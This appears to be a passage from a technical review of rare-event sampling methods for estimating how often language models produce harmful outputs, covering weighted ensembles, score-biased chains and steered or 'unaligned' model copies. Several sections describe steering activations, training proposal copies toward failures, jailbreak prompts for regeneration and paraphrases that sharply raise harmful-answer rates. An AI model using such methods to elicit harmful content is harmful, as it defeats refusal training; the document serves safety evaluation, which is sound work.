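If a failure has probability 10⁻⁵, 10,000 ordinary responses have only a 10% chance of containing even one example. *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this shortage by raising the score threshold in stages, so that there are examples to learn from at each stage.

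Suppose one ordinary response in ten passes the first threshold, and each later threshold is ten times harder to pass than the one before. Of 10,000 ordinary responses, about 1,000 pass the first, which may be enough to train a twist for it. Sampling with that twist produces responses that pass the second threshold, and the fifth stage reaches failures that have probability 10⁻⁵ among ordinary responses.

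The levels resemble those in RareTrap, but here researchers can limit their use to training the twist. If they then freeze the twist and estimate p with new samples, badly chosen levels make the estimate noisier but do not bias it. The approach still depends on moderately bad responses beginning in the same way as failures. Otherwise, the early stages of training make the twist favour the wrong prefixes.

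*Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) combines twists with self-distillation, in which a model is trained on its own outputs. Each round can make the desired outputs more common in the next round's training data. An estimate of p must still use the original model's probabilities in the weights, because the retrained model has a different failure rate.

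*Foresight* (Fan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) obtains exact examples of rare molecular events without waiting for them to happen. Because the simulated dynamics are reversible, the method can start in the rare state, let the molecule relax to an ordinary one and read the path backwards. The number of examples then depends on how often the molecule returns to the ordinary state, not on how rarely it leaves. Text generation is not reversible in this way, so researchers cannot start from a harmful ending and run the model backwards.

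### Weighted ensemble sampling

Weighted ensemble sampling needs no training. Gary Huber and Sangtae Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other, and Liu and colleagues adapted it to language models. Here a particle's weight is the share of the model's total probability that the particle represents, so the weights always add up to 1. The sampler starts with N empty prefixes of weight 1/N and repeats three steps:

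1. Extend every prefix by a fixed number of tokens, drawn from the original model. The weights do not change.
2. Sort the prefixes into bins that should separate likely failures from unlikely ones.
3. Give every occupied bin about the same number of particles. Within each bin, draw the new particles from the old ones in proportion to their weights, then divide the bin's total weight equally among them.

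When the responses are complete, the sum of the weights of the failing ones is the estimate of p.

Suppose there are eight prefixes, each with weight 1/8, and one of them looks dangerous. The sampler puts the dangerous prefix in one bin and the other seven in another, and allocates four particles to each bin. It reduces the seven harmless prefixes to four particles with weight 7/32 each, and splits the dangerous prefix into four copies with weight 1/32 each, a quarter of its original weight. The sampler then explores four continuations of the dangerous prefix instead of one.

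### Why the bins cannot bias the estimate

The proof tracks the total failure probability that the particles represent, which is the sum of each particle's weight times the true chance that its prefix will end in failure. This sum starts at p, because every particle begins as an empty prefix and the weights add up to 1. It ends as the total weight of the failing responses, which is the estimate.

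Extending the prefixes leaves the sum unchanged on average, because the original model samples the new tokens and a prefix's failure chance is by definition the average of its continuations' failure chances.

Resampling also leaves it unchanged on average. Suppose a bin has total weight W and receives n new particles. The sampler copies a particle with weight w into each of the n places with probability w/W, so the expected number of copies is nw/W. Each copy has weight W/n, so the copies' expected total weight is w, regardless of n or the bin's boundaries.

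The estimate is therefore unbiased for any number of particles and any choice of bins, including random ones. The rule for sorting prefixes into bins can depend on anything that has happened so far in the run. Liu and colleagues' formula for the error with very large populations requires stronger assumptions, including fixed bins. In their experiments, they group prefixes by clustering the current particles, so they treat the formula as an approximation.

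### The cost of bad bins

One of the two sources of variance in the estimate is the randomness of the next tokens. A particle with weight w adds w²U to the variance, where U is the variance of the chance of failure after the next block of tokens. Splitting a dangerous prefix reduces this part because it replaces one heavy particle with several lighter ones.

The other source is resampling. For each bin it adds

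W²V/n

where V is the variance of the true failure chances among the prefixes in that bin. If all the prefixes in every bin are equally likely to fail, V is zero and resampling adds no error. The bins do not have to predict the failure chances themselves. They only have to group prefixes with similar chances.

For example, suppose one bin has half the total weight and contains 1,000 equally weighted prefixes. One of these has a 1% chance of failing and the others never fail, so the bin contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶ to p. If the sampler reduces the bin to 512 particles, it drops the dangerous prefix in 60% of runs. The formula gives a standard deviation of 7 × 10⁻⁶ for this step, larger than the bin's whole contribution. If the dangerous prefix had its own bin, resampling would add no error.

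Resampling adds variance that brute-force sampling avoids, so weighted ensemble sampling is more efficient than brute force only if splitting removes more variance than resampling adds.

Liu and colleagues first bin prefixes by clustering the model's internal activations, then switch to the severity score at a later checkpoint. They don't use the score from the start because it mostly measures what the text already contains, so early prefixes that would continue very differently can have similar scores. A developer without access to activations could use the score throughout or take embeddings from another model.

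### Three approaches at the same budget

Liu and colleagues compared their method with twisted SMC and LMTailRisk. LMTailRisk, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026), does importance sampling from unsafe versions of the target model. One test used a TinyStories model and a prompt about a girl who finds a huge old cabinet. A large brute-force run estimated the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each method could use 14,336 samples per run, and the results cover 40 random seeds.

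| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation between runs (× 10⁻⁵) | Runs with an estimate of zero | Samples that fail | Efficiency relative to brute force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.31 | 12.5% | 44.7% | 0.47 |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.72 | 10.9% | 45.0% | 0.63 |
| Weighted ensemble, random bins | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 97.3% | 0.38 |
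| Weighted ensemble, layer-4 activations, then score | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 76.7% | 2.16 |

Efficiency is the variance of brute force divided by the variance of the method, for the same number of samples. Liu and colleagues report it only for the weighted ensemble. Applying their formula to the standard deviations of the other two methods gives 0.47 and 0.63, so both were less efficient than brute force. Counting the computation used to train these two methods would lower the figures further.

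How often a method returns zero matters as well as its variance. Brute force with 14,336 samples would return zero in 84% of runs, whereas twisted SMC did so in 12.5%. Twisted SMC's standard deviation was three times its mean, which implies that a few runs gave estimates far above the true value. A developer who can do only one run may prefer a method that usually finds a failure, but should not trust its estimate of the probability.

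With bins based only on the score, 97.3% of the final responses were toxic, but the method was less efficient than brute force. Many of those responses probably descended from a few prefixes that happened to turn toxic early. The number of distinct ancestors of the toxic responses would be more informative than the share of responses that are toxic.

The best version of the weighted ensemble needed about half as many samples as brute force. This gain is modest, and Liu and colleagues selected that version from several choices of layer and switching point. A similar version that used only the latest token's activations in layer 3 had an efficiency of 1.01.

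Liu and colleagues also emphasise that each mean estimate is close to the reference value, with errors of 4.2% for the best version and 10.5% for twisted SMC. These differences are too small to interpret, because the reference value comes from 13 toxic stories in about a million and has a relative error of 28%. The best version's mean over 40 runs also has a standard error of about 26% of the true probability.

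The other test used harmful requests and Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per run and five runs. The weighted ensemble, with activations followed by the score, again came closest to the reference values:

| Type of request | Reference probability | Twisted SMC | LMTailRisk | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.18% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 0.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
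| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

These failures are common enough to measure by ordinary sampling. For disinformation, an estimate from 1,024 ordinary samples would have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points, compared with 0.52 for the weighted ensemble. For hate and harassment, the figures are 0.60 and 0.76, so the weighted ensemble was no better. Its estimates varied less than ordinary sampling's would for illegal goods, the rarest of the three, but five runs are too few to measure the spread accurately.

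The trained proposals worked badly in this test. Only 1.56% of twisted SMC's disinformation samples were failures, compared with 2.34% for LMTailRisk and 2.59% for the original model, so the twists made failures less common. The comparison therefore only shows how these methods perform when training goes poorly. In their own tests, Angell and colleagues matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

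### Changing the definition of failure

Because the weighted ensemble takes its tokens from the original model, researchers can rescore the finished responses under a new definition of failure without introducing bias, which is useful when a judge's rubric changes after a run. Liu and colleagues tested this with a story prompt about a rhinoceros. After sampling, they lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3, which raised the true probability of failure from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴.

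The weighted ensemble's reused samples gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ when its bins were based on layer-4 activations and then the score. Reused samples from twisted SMC gave 1.13 × 10⁻⁴, which is 61% too low, and those from LMTailRisk gave 1.21 × 10⁻⁴. A proposal trained for the most toxic stories rarely produces the milder ones that the new definition adds. An ideal proposal for the old definition would never produce them, so no weight could correct for their absence.

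Reuse can give an imprecise answer if the new definition adds a failure unrelated to the old one, such as leaking a password, because the bins will not have directed any extra samples towards it.

### Failures that appear late

Both methods rely on some prefixes being more likely than others to lead to harmful outputs. If every response had the same one-in-a-million chance of ending with a harmful sentence, whatever came before it, splitting prefixes would not help. A weighted ensemble that resampled only before that sentence could do no better than brute force. A twisted proposal could still make the harmful sentence more likely, but only if training had produced an example of it.

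In a harder case, the early tokens affect the outcome, but the score does not reflect this. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted prefixes. Ten of them mention a locked cabinet, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of turning toxic later. The other 990 always end harmlessly, though 100 of them contain a rude word. The failure probability is 10⁻⁵, all of it from the ten cabinet prefixes.

A poorly trained twist might respond mainly to rude words, giving the rude prefixes a value of 0.5 and all the others 0.001. Resampling then keeps, on average, only 0.2 copies in total of the ten cabinet stories, and in 82% of runs it drops all ten. Even an accurate later twist cannot recover them. In the remaining runs, each surviving copy carries the weight of 51 original particles, so the estimate is typically at least five times too high.

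The weighted ensemble is more robust here because every occupied bin keeps its share of particles. Suppose it puts the 100 rude prefixes in one bin and the other 900 in a second, and gives each bin 500 new particles. The second bin then keeps five or six copies of cabinet stories on average and loses them all in only 0.4% of runs. But if the score stays uninformative for ten more checkpoints, the random draws within that bin eliminate the cabinet stories in about 41% of runs.

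Waiting to resample until the score is informative would avoid some of these losses. Systematic resampling within each bin would also reduce them without biasing the estimate. Neither change helps if the score strongly favors the wrong partial outputs.

### Low ESS as a warning

Wang, Yu and colleagues' *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* provides evidence from mathematical reasoning that the ESS can predict failed runs. Each particle is a partly written solution, and the target is a power of the model's own distribution, which favours solutions to which the model already gives high probability. When the sampler copies a particle, it also copies the model's stored calculations for that prefix, so the model doesn't have to process the text again.

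On the MATH500 benchmark, the method answered 80.6% of problems correctly. It finished 95% of them within 74 seconds, compared with 1,318 seconds for a method that revises one solution at a time with the same budget. A low minimum ESS/N during a run strongly predicted failure, and the choice of resampling scheme made little difference.

In the cabinet example, the ESS falls to 104 out of 1,000 just before the sampler drops the cabinet stories, which would be a clear warning. The finding may not fully apply to rare harmful outputs, because a maths run succeeds if it reaches one correct answer, while a probability estimate has to represent every important kind of failure.

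In Liu and colleagues' toxic-story comparison, a high ESS did not mean that a method reliably found toxic stories. The weighted ensemble with random bins had an ESS of 4,085, more than five times that of any other method in the table, but 91% of its runs found none.

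## Sampling whole outputs under a score bias

Twists and weighted ensembles act on unfinished responses, so they need an early sign of which responses will be harmful. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid this need by scoring only complete responses. Their method, adapted from statistical physics and chemistry, repeatedly rewrites part of a response while increasing a bias towards extreme scores in stages. It is the closest existing system to a temperature schedule over a language model's complete outputs.

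### Cutting a response and regenerating the rest

Let p(x) be the probability that the target model writes the response x to a fixed prompt, and let φ(x) be the response's score. For a bias strength s, the method samples from

p_s(x) = p(x) exp(sφ(x)) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the average of exp(sφ) over the model's ordinary responses. This is the annealed target from earlier, with f = exp(φ) and λ = s. A positive s favours high scores, a negative s favours low ones, and s = 0 gives the original model.

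The move step is transition path sampling, which scientists first used to simulate the paths of physical systems. It cuts the response at a random position, deletes everything after the cut and has the target model write a new ending. The new response x′ replaces x with probability

min(1, exp(s(φ(x′) − φ(x))))

The model's own probabilities cancel, as they do in the earlier move that rewrites the end of a prompt, so the method needs only texts and scores. It can therefore work on a commercial model if the provider lets users continue a partly written response.

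In a conference talk, Dorman and colleagues illustrate the moves with the prompt "The sky is" and a score called the automated readability index (ARI):

ARI = 4.71 × characters per word + 0.5 × words per sentence − 21.43

A higher ARI means the text is harder to read. The response "blue and cloudy. What day is it?" has an ARI of −3.86. The first move changes it to "blue, radiant and dazzling", which raises the ARI to 2.26, so the sampler accepts. The next move replaces "dazzling" with "cloudy", and the ARI falls to 0.91. The sampler would accept this change with probability 0.87, which corresponds to s = 0.1. At s = 1, the probability would be 0.26. Here the sampler rejects the change and counts the old text a second time.

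A chain is a sequence of such moves that starts from one ordinary response. After a fixed number of moves, the bias increases and the chain continues from its current text, which is already close to typical for the new target. Some chains move towards high scores and others towards low ones. The chains run independently, without the resampling of sequential Monte Carlo. This prevents copies of one chain from filling the population, but it also means that a stuck chain can't be replaced by a copy of a better one.

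### One probability curve from many bias strengths

Strongly biased chains produce extreme texts, but the number of these texts does not show how common they are under the original model. Dorman and colleagues recover the original probabilities with the multistate Bennett acceptance ratio (MBAR), a standard tool in molecular simulation. MBAR treats all the samples as draws from a single mixture of the biased distributions. If a share αⱼ of the samples comes from bias strength sⱼ, the importance weight of a sample is

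w(x) = 1 / Σⱼ [αⱼ exp(sⱼφ(x)) / Z(sⱼ)]

To estimate the probability of a range of scores, MBAR adds the weights of the samples in that range and divides by the total number of samples. Doing this for every range gives the whole probability curve. The weights depend on the unknown values Z(sⱼ), but each Z(sⱼ) is also a weighted average of exp(sⱼφ) over the same samples, so MBAR can solve for all the Z(sⱼ) together.

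Using several bias strengths removes the conflict that MHIS faces with its single temperature. In the earlier simple model, a single bias strong enough to make half the draws fail needed about 66 million draws. Suppose we instead use seven bias strengths that shift the mean by 0 to 6 standard deviations in steps of one. Multiplying the estimated ratios between neighbouring values of Z would then give a 10% error with about 12,000 independent draws. MBAR should need fewer, because it uses every sample at every bias strength.

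This works only if neighbouring distributions overlap. Dorman and colleagues estimate the probability that a sample drawn at one bias strength would also appear at another, and require it to be at least 0.03 for neighbouring strengths. Their schedules passed this test. If the overlap is too small, researchers can add chains at intermediate strengths and keep the existing samples.

### Eight million children's stories

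Dorman and colleagues studied two scores on TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter version of the children's story model. One was the ARI, chosen because a model trained on simple stories should rarely write difficult text. The other was log p(x), the log-probability of the response, which makes the biased distribution proportional to p(x)^(1+s). Wang, Yu and colleagues used the same kind of target for mathematical reasoning.

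For each score, the method generated about eight million responses. Dorman and colleagues dropped the first 10% of each chain's moves at each bias strength. They also dropped any bias strength at which the Gelman–Rubin statistic exceeded 1.1. This statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them, and is close to 1 when the chains agree. About seven million samples remained, including 200,000 ordinary responses. The researchers compared these samples with 4.1 million ordinary responses, which took about the same number of generated tokens because each move rewrites only half a response on average.

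Ordinary sampling found ARI values only within the range of the training data, while the biased samples went well beyond it. The plotted densities extend to roughly 10⁻¹⁰ for the ARI and 10⁻¹⁴ for the log-probability. In the talk, Dorman and colleagues report probabilities as low as 10⁻¹⁴ from about a million samples, and call this a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. The factor appears to be the 10¹⁴ ordinary responses needed to find one such text on average, divided by those million samples. It is not based on measured errors, and with seven or eight million samples it would be closer to 10⁷.

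Dorman and colleagues also tested the method on four other prompts, chosen to cover a wide range of ARI values. It reached further into the tail than ordinary sampling in every case except the low-ARI tail for one prompt, which they suggest needs a different schedule.

### Errors in the tail

Dorman and colleagues measured random error by repeatedly resampling the chains with replacement and recalculating the curve. In the tails, the resulting 96% confidence intervals were much narrower, relative to the estimates, than those from ordinary sampling. One version of the comparison uses the MBAR estimate as the true value where ordinary sampling found no texts, so it assumes that MBAR is right there.

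Dorman and colleagues also compared the final curve with one based on only the first half of the moves at each bias strength. Most estimates changed little, but some in the tails changed by nearly 100% of their final value. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude. This may be optimistic for the worst cases, where the shorter run could have given almost twice the final estimate or almost zero.

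The changes were similar to the random errors or slightly smaller. Dorman and colleagues recommend longer chains over extra chains, because extra chains reduce only the random error, while longer chains also give each chain more time to reach its target distribution. Neither check can detect texts that every chain missed, because both use only the chains' samples.

### Endless words

In a separate run of 2.1 million responses, Dorman and colleagues examined the texts with very high ARI values. Many consisted of repetition rather than sophisticated prose. One story introduced "a friend named Trurururu" and then repeated "ru" more than 50 times. Each repetition adds two characters without starting a new word, which raises the average word length and therefore the ARI.

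For most responses, a higher ARI goes with a slightly lower probability. The extreme texts are an exception, because the model assigns them fairly high probability even though no person would write them. Dorman and colleagues suggest that the model repeats itself when it leaves the range of its training data. They propose filtering by the number of repeated tokens, which takes little compute and can be done while the model is still writing, whereas the ARI requires whole sentences.

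The repetition also trapped the chains. If the cut falls inside the repeated syllables, the model tends to keep repeating them. If it falls earlier, the model usually writes an ordinary ending with a much lower score, which the sampler rarely accepts. At s = 1, for example, it would accept a drop from 12 to 2 about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Five tokens with known probabilities

Because Dorman and colleagues had no independent measurements of the deep tail, Yang and colleagues tested the method on events whose probabilities they could verify. Each event was that a chosen token appeared anywhere in a ten-token response from GPT-2 Small, an older OpenAI model with about 120 million parameters.

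They could measure the probability of such an event precisely without seeing the token. For each ordinary response, they added up the probabilities the model gave the token at successive positions, stopping if it appeared. The average of these sums is the probability of the event. They used the token's average log-probability over the ten positions as the score for the biased chains. For each token, they ran ten chains through bias strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, which, together with some ordinary responses, gave a total of 128,000 responses.

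| Token | Verified probability | Expected hits in 128,000 ordinary responses | Share of samples containing the token | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mere | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| atten | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| iminary | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |
| sembly | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.015 | 0 | 0 |
| soDeliveryDate | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |

The method gave good estimates for the two most common tokens but never found the other three. Yang and colleagues' own method, which samples from an altered copy of the model, found all five with less computation. They attribute the misses to the cut-and-regenerate moves, which they describe as too local to find isolated groups of rare texts. They also warn that chains can miss an event entirely and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test.

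A weak bias could explain the zeros equally well. The bias made "mere" only 1.7 times as common as in ordinary responses, and "atten" 5.8 times. If it had made "iminary" 5.8 times as common, 128,000 independent samples would contain 1.3 hits on average, and 27% of runs would have none. The two rarest tokens would average fewer than 0.1 hits.

The bias was weak because the score is an average over ten positions. Suppose one opening makes the token 1,000 times as likely at a single position and has no effect elsewhere. At s = 1, the strongest bias in the test, the response's weight rises by a factor of 1,000^(1/10), or about 2. The full factor of 1,000 would require s = 10. Yang and colleagues used the same schedule for every token and did not tune it, so the test shows that this schedule fails on rare tokens, but not whether a stronger bias would succeed.

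### Failures that no chain reaches

Local moves can still be a serious problem. An early token can change only if the cut falls before it, which is unlikely, and the new text then loses most of what gave the old text its high score. In Dorman and colleagues' published algorithm, the earliest possible cut comes after the first generated token, so each chain keeps its first token for the whole run.

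Suppose failures fall into two groups. Those in the first group have a combined probability of 10⁻⁶. They begin with common words, and chains can reach them through a series of gradually rising scores. Those in the second group all begin with one unusual word, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴. After this word, 5% of responses fail and the rest have ordinary scores. The second group therefore has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and contains five sixths of all failures. But if ten chains start from ordinary responses, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of them starts with the unusual word. In nearly every run, the chains would agree on an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, a sixth of the true value.

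If cuts were allowed before the first token, the chain could in principle reach the second group. But with 100-token responses, only about 1% of moves would rewrite the whole text, and one in 10,000 of those rewrites would begin with the unusual word. A strongly biased chain that already has a high-scoring text would reject nearly all the harmless responses that begin this way, so it would need about 20 million moves to find a failure from the second group. Ordinary sampling would need about 200,000 responses.

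Adding ordinary responses to the mixture doesn't solve this problem either. Among 200,000 of them, about one would be a failure from the second group. If the ordinary responses were used alone, that failure would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the estimated probability. But MBAR calculates weights from scores alone and assumes that the biased chains have sampled high-scoring texts of every kind. It would give this failure the same tiny weight as a failure from the first group with the same score, so the estimate would barely change.

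### A finer or a stronger schedule

A finer schedule helps when neighbouring distributions overlap too little. Dorman and colleagues recommend spacing the bias levels more closely near a phase transition, where a small increase in bias changes the typical text abruptly. They also suggest increasing the bias only once the chains agree, which would avoid choosing a schedule by hand for each prompt.

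In Yang and colleagues' test, smaller steps between 0.1 and 1.0 would not have increased the maximum bias. The schedule would have to extend much further, perhaps to 10 or beyond, with enough intermediate steps to keep the distributions overlapping. Even then, a token that is improbable after every opening would remain hard to find, because the score rewards openings that make the token likely, not the token itself.

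When failures fall into separate groups, smaller steps help only if the chains can still move between the groups while the bias is weak. Dorman and colleagues suggest parallel tempering, in which chains at different bias strengths run side by side and sometimes swap texts. A chain stuck in repetition could then receive a text from a less biased chain. Swapping would not help with the unusual first word if no chain had produced it.

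Changing how the model regenerates text could help more. Dorman and colleagues propose infilling models, which can rewrite the beginning or middle of a text while keeping its ending. Another option is to give the model a jailbreak prompt when it writes new endings, so that extreme ones become more common. The acceptance rule would then have to include the probabilities of the new and old endings under both the original prompt and the jailbreak prompt, so the method would no longer work from texts and scores alone.

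## Altered copies of the model as proposals

Score-biased sampling changes a response piece by piece, so its chains can get stuck near where they started. An altered copy of the target model writes each response from scratch. If the alteration makes failures common, ordinary sampling from the copy will find them. The copy also suits importance sampling, because both models assign a probability to every possible response. Researchers can calculate the exact importance weight of a response from the copy by running the original model over the same text.

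### One weight from many tokens

For a response of L tokens, the importance weight is a product with one factor per token:

w(x) = p(x₁)/q(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁)/q(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_L | x₁ … x_L₋₁)/q(x_L | x₁ … x_L₋₁)

As in the earlier 100-dimensional example, small differences multiply. Suppose the copy makes every token of one 50-token failure 10% more likely and every token of a second 50-token failure 10% less likely. The first failure has a weight of 0.0085 and the second has a weight of 194, about 23,000 times as large.

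A copy of the model with altered activations or weights can still produce every failure that the original can, because softmax never returns exactly zero. The estimate therefore stays unbiased. Cutting off the copy's least likely tokens during sampling would remove this guarantee.

### Steering a model towards its own failures

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* first shows that checking a single response per request can miss many harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

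One method estimates the probability of a harmful answer to each request by steering the target model's activations so that it gives such answers more often, then weighting the results to correct for the steering. Stronger steering produces more failures but moves the steered copy further from the original model. To limit this difference, the method mixes some of the original model's distribution into each token choice. It can also switch to the original model after a set number of tokens, after which every factor in the weight equals 1.

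Mixing the original model's distribution into the altered copy's limits the size of the weights, but the limit is useful only for short passages. If the original supplies half of each token's distribution, each token multiplies the weight by at most 2. The weight is therefore at most 1,024 after ten tokens sampled from the mixture, but the limit rises to about 10³⁰ after a hundred.

An automatic search chooses the steering strength, the mixing share and the switching point. It samples responses under random settings, keeps the harmful ones and gives them importance weights. It then picks the setting under which these weighted failures are most probable. This approximately minimises the KL divergence from the event posterior to the proposal, and that divergence determines how many draws importance sampling needs. The search used a tenth of the requests and chose one setting for all of them,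 so the proposal may be unsuitable for a request that leads to unusual failures.

Estimates from 1,000 weighted responses per request generally agreed with reference estimates from 10,000 ordinary responses. Angell and colleagues report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and that 500 samples can estimate probabilities of around 10⁻⁴. But at 10⁻⁴, the 10,000 ordinary responses contain only one failure on average, so the reference estimate has a relative error of about 100%. The comparison also excludes requests whose reference estimate is zero. At a true probability of 10⁻⁵, this removes 90% of requests, and the reference estimates for the rest are at least ten times too high. The test is therefore much more informative for probabilities of 10⁻³ and above.

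The method also worked for two failures that ordinary questions can cause, hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It was always at least as accurate as brute force with the same number of samples, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer failure.

### Small changes in wording

The estimates can change greatly when a request is reworded. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 requests. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the most harmful paraphrase. Nobody has verified the smaller figure, but ordinary sampling supports the pattern. In a test of 100 requests with 100 responses each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst paraphrases.

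A failure probability for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to deployment. Given a distribution of queries, the chance that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

where F(τ) is the share of queries at or below τ. If 1% of the evaluation queries are above τ, for example, the chance for 100 new ones is 63%. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to make such forecasts for the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test, because a random split puts paraphrases of practically every request in both groups. Real users would also ask about subjects that the evaluation set does not cover.

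The method requires access to the model's weights and some failures to guide the search for a good setting. Yang and colleagues first explain what makes a proposal efficient, then remove the need for those failures.

### Event scarcity and weight dispersion

The error formula introduced earlier with importance sampling separates two ways in which a proposal can be inefficient. To derive it, let π(x) be the event posterior, and let g(x) be the distribution of the proposal's failing responses. The original model writes a particular failure with probability p × π(x), and the proposal writes it with probability r × g(x), where r is the share of the proposal's responses that fail. The failure's weight is therefore

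w(x) = (p/r) × π(x)/g(x)

Each draw contributes w(x) to the estimate if it fails and 0 otherwise. Since χ² is the average of (π/g)² over g, minus 1, the average squared contribution is

r × (p/r)² × (1 + χ²) = p²(1 + χ²)/r

Subtracting the squared mean, p², gives the variance of one draw. Dividing by Np² then gives the squared relative error of the estimate from N draws:

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

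The first term in the brackets measures event scarcity, which is high when few of the proposal's responses fail. The second measures weight dispersion, which is high when the proposal produces the various failures in very different proportions from the original model.

Suppose the original model has two possible failures, A with probability 9 × 10⁻⁷ and B with probability 10⁻⁷. One proposal fails in 20% of its responses and keeps the 9-to-1 ratio between A and B. Its χ² is zero, the bracket equals 4, and reaching a 10% error takes 400 draws. Another proposal fails in 90% of its responses, but 99% of its failures are B. Its χ² is 80, the bracket equals 89, and reaching a 10% error takes 8,900 draws. The second proposal looks better for a red team that only wants examples, because it fails more often.

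### Training on a substitute for the failure

Iterative Unalignment, a method by Yang and colleagues, trains a copy of the target model to serve as the proposal. Each training round samples 128 responses from the current copy and adjusts its weights. After 300 rounds, the method freezes the copy and draws new responses from it for the estimate. Poor training therefore increases the random error but does not bias the estimate.

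A yes-or-no verdict gives no guidance until something fails, so the method trains on a surrogate, a graded score that can improve before any failure occurs. In the main tests, a response again fails if it contains a chosen token, and the surrogate is that token's average log-probability under the copy.

The surrogate guides the search, but the original yes-or-no verdict determines which responses count. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then deletes data. If a surrogate rewarded only the delete command, the copy would also produce many failed attempts without the permissions, which waste samples but count as zero in the estimate. A surrogate that ignores one way of deleting data does more damage, because the copy may rarely use that method, and each harmful response that does use it then gets a very large weight.

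Yang and colleagues tested imperfect surrogates with a copy of the model trained to produce the token "connect". They used it to estimate the probabilities of broader events, in which other tokens also counted, and narrower events, which required additional tokens. The error grew as the events became broader or narrower than the one the copy was trained to produce.

### A penalty on drifting away

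Training on the surrogate alone would make the copy repeat whichever failures were easiest to reach. Iterative Unalignment therefore maximises the average of

S(x) − β × Σₜ KLₜ

where S is the surrogate and β is the strength of the penalty. KLₜ is the divergence from the copy's distribution for token t to the original's. It covers every token in the vocabulary, including those the copy did not choose, so one response provides detailed feedback.

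As in training investigator models, 1/β acts roughly like λ in annealing, so a weaker penalty concentrates the copy on responses with high surrogate scores.

The penalty also discourages the copy from making failures more likely. Raising the probability of failure from 10⁻⁹ to 30% requires a KL divergence of at least 5.6 nats, even if the copy preserves the failures' relative probabilities. In Yang and colleagues' tests, a weak fixed penalty let the copy concentrate on a few failures, which led to severe underestimates. With a strong fixed penalty, many batches contained no failures.

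They also tried a penalty that measured the divergence on the original model's responses, but it did not control the weights because those responses almost never fail. Applying the penalty only to failing responses left the early rounds unconstrained.

### Adjusting the penalty with the ESS

The method adjusts β after every round:

β_new = β × exp(0.01 × (target − ESS/N))

The rule strengthens the penalty when the ESS is below the target and weakens it, down to a fixed minimum, when the ESS is above the target. Until 10% of the responses fail, the rule uses the ESS of the whole batch and a target of 0.5%. After that, it uses the ESS of the failing responses alone, divided by their number, with a target of 10%.

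PE-SMC's rule for choosing λ also uses the ESS, but it can calculate the effect of any larger λ from the scores it already has. Iterative Unalignment changes the proposal itself, so it has to sample again to measure the effect. It can also reverse a change, whereas λ in PE-SMC only increases.

With the published settings, the rule can do little to correct a collapse. The ESS of 128 responses cannot be below 1, so ESS/N is at least 0.78%. This is above the first target, so in the first phase the rule can only weaken the penalty. In the second phase it can strengthen the penalty by at most 0.1% per round, or about 35% over all 300 rounds. The penalty's initial strength probably provides most of the restraint.

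### When the ESS looks best and coverage is worst

For a very large sample, the ESS of the failing responses divided by their number equals 1/(1 + χ²), so it measures the relevant dispersion. The estimate from a small sample can be badly misleading. In a toy example from Yang and colleagues, the event is spread along a line, and the proposal concentrates on one side of it and neglects the other. Most batches contain no draws from the neglected side, so the measured χ² is far below its true value.

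For example, suppose each side has half of the event posterior and the proposal preserves the relative probabilities within each side. Each batch contains 128 failing responses.

| Share of the proposal's failures on the neglected side | True ESS/N | Batches that miss this side entirely | KL from proposal to event posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | almost none | 0 |
| 10% | 36% | 0.0001% | 0.37 |
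| 1% | 4% | 28% | 0.64 |
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 98.7% | 0.69 |
| 0.0001% | 0.0004% | 99.99% | 0.69 |

In a batch that misses the neglected side, all the weights are equal and the measured ESS/N is 100%. When the neglected side receives 1% of the failures, most batches include at least one of them, and its large weight reveals the problem. At 0.01%, nearly every batch misses that side, so the measured ESS/N is 100% even though the estimate includes only half of the true failure probability. A rule that adjusts β from these weights would then relax the penalty when the copy had almost stopped sampling half of the event.

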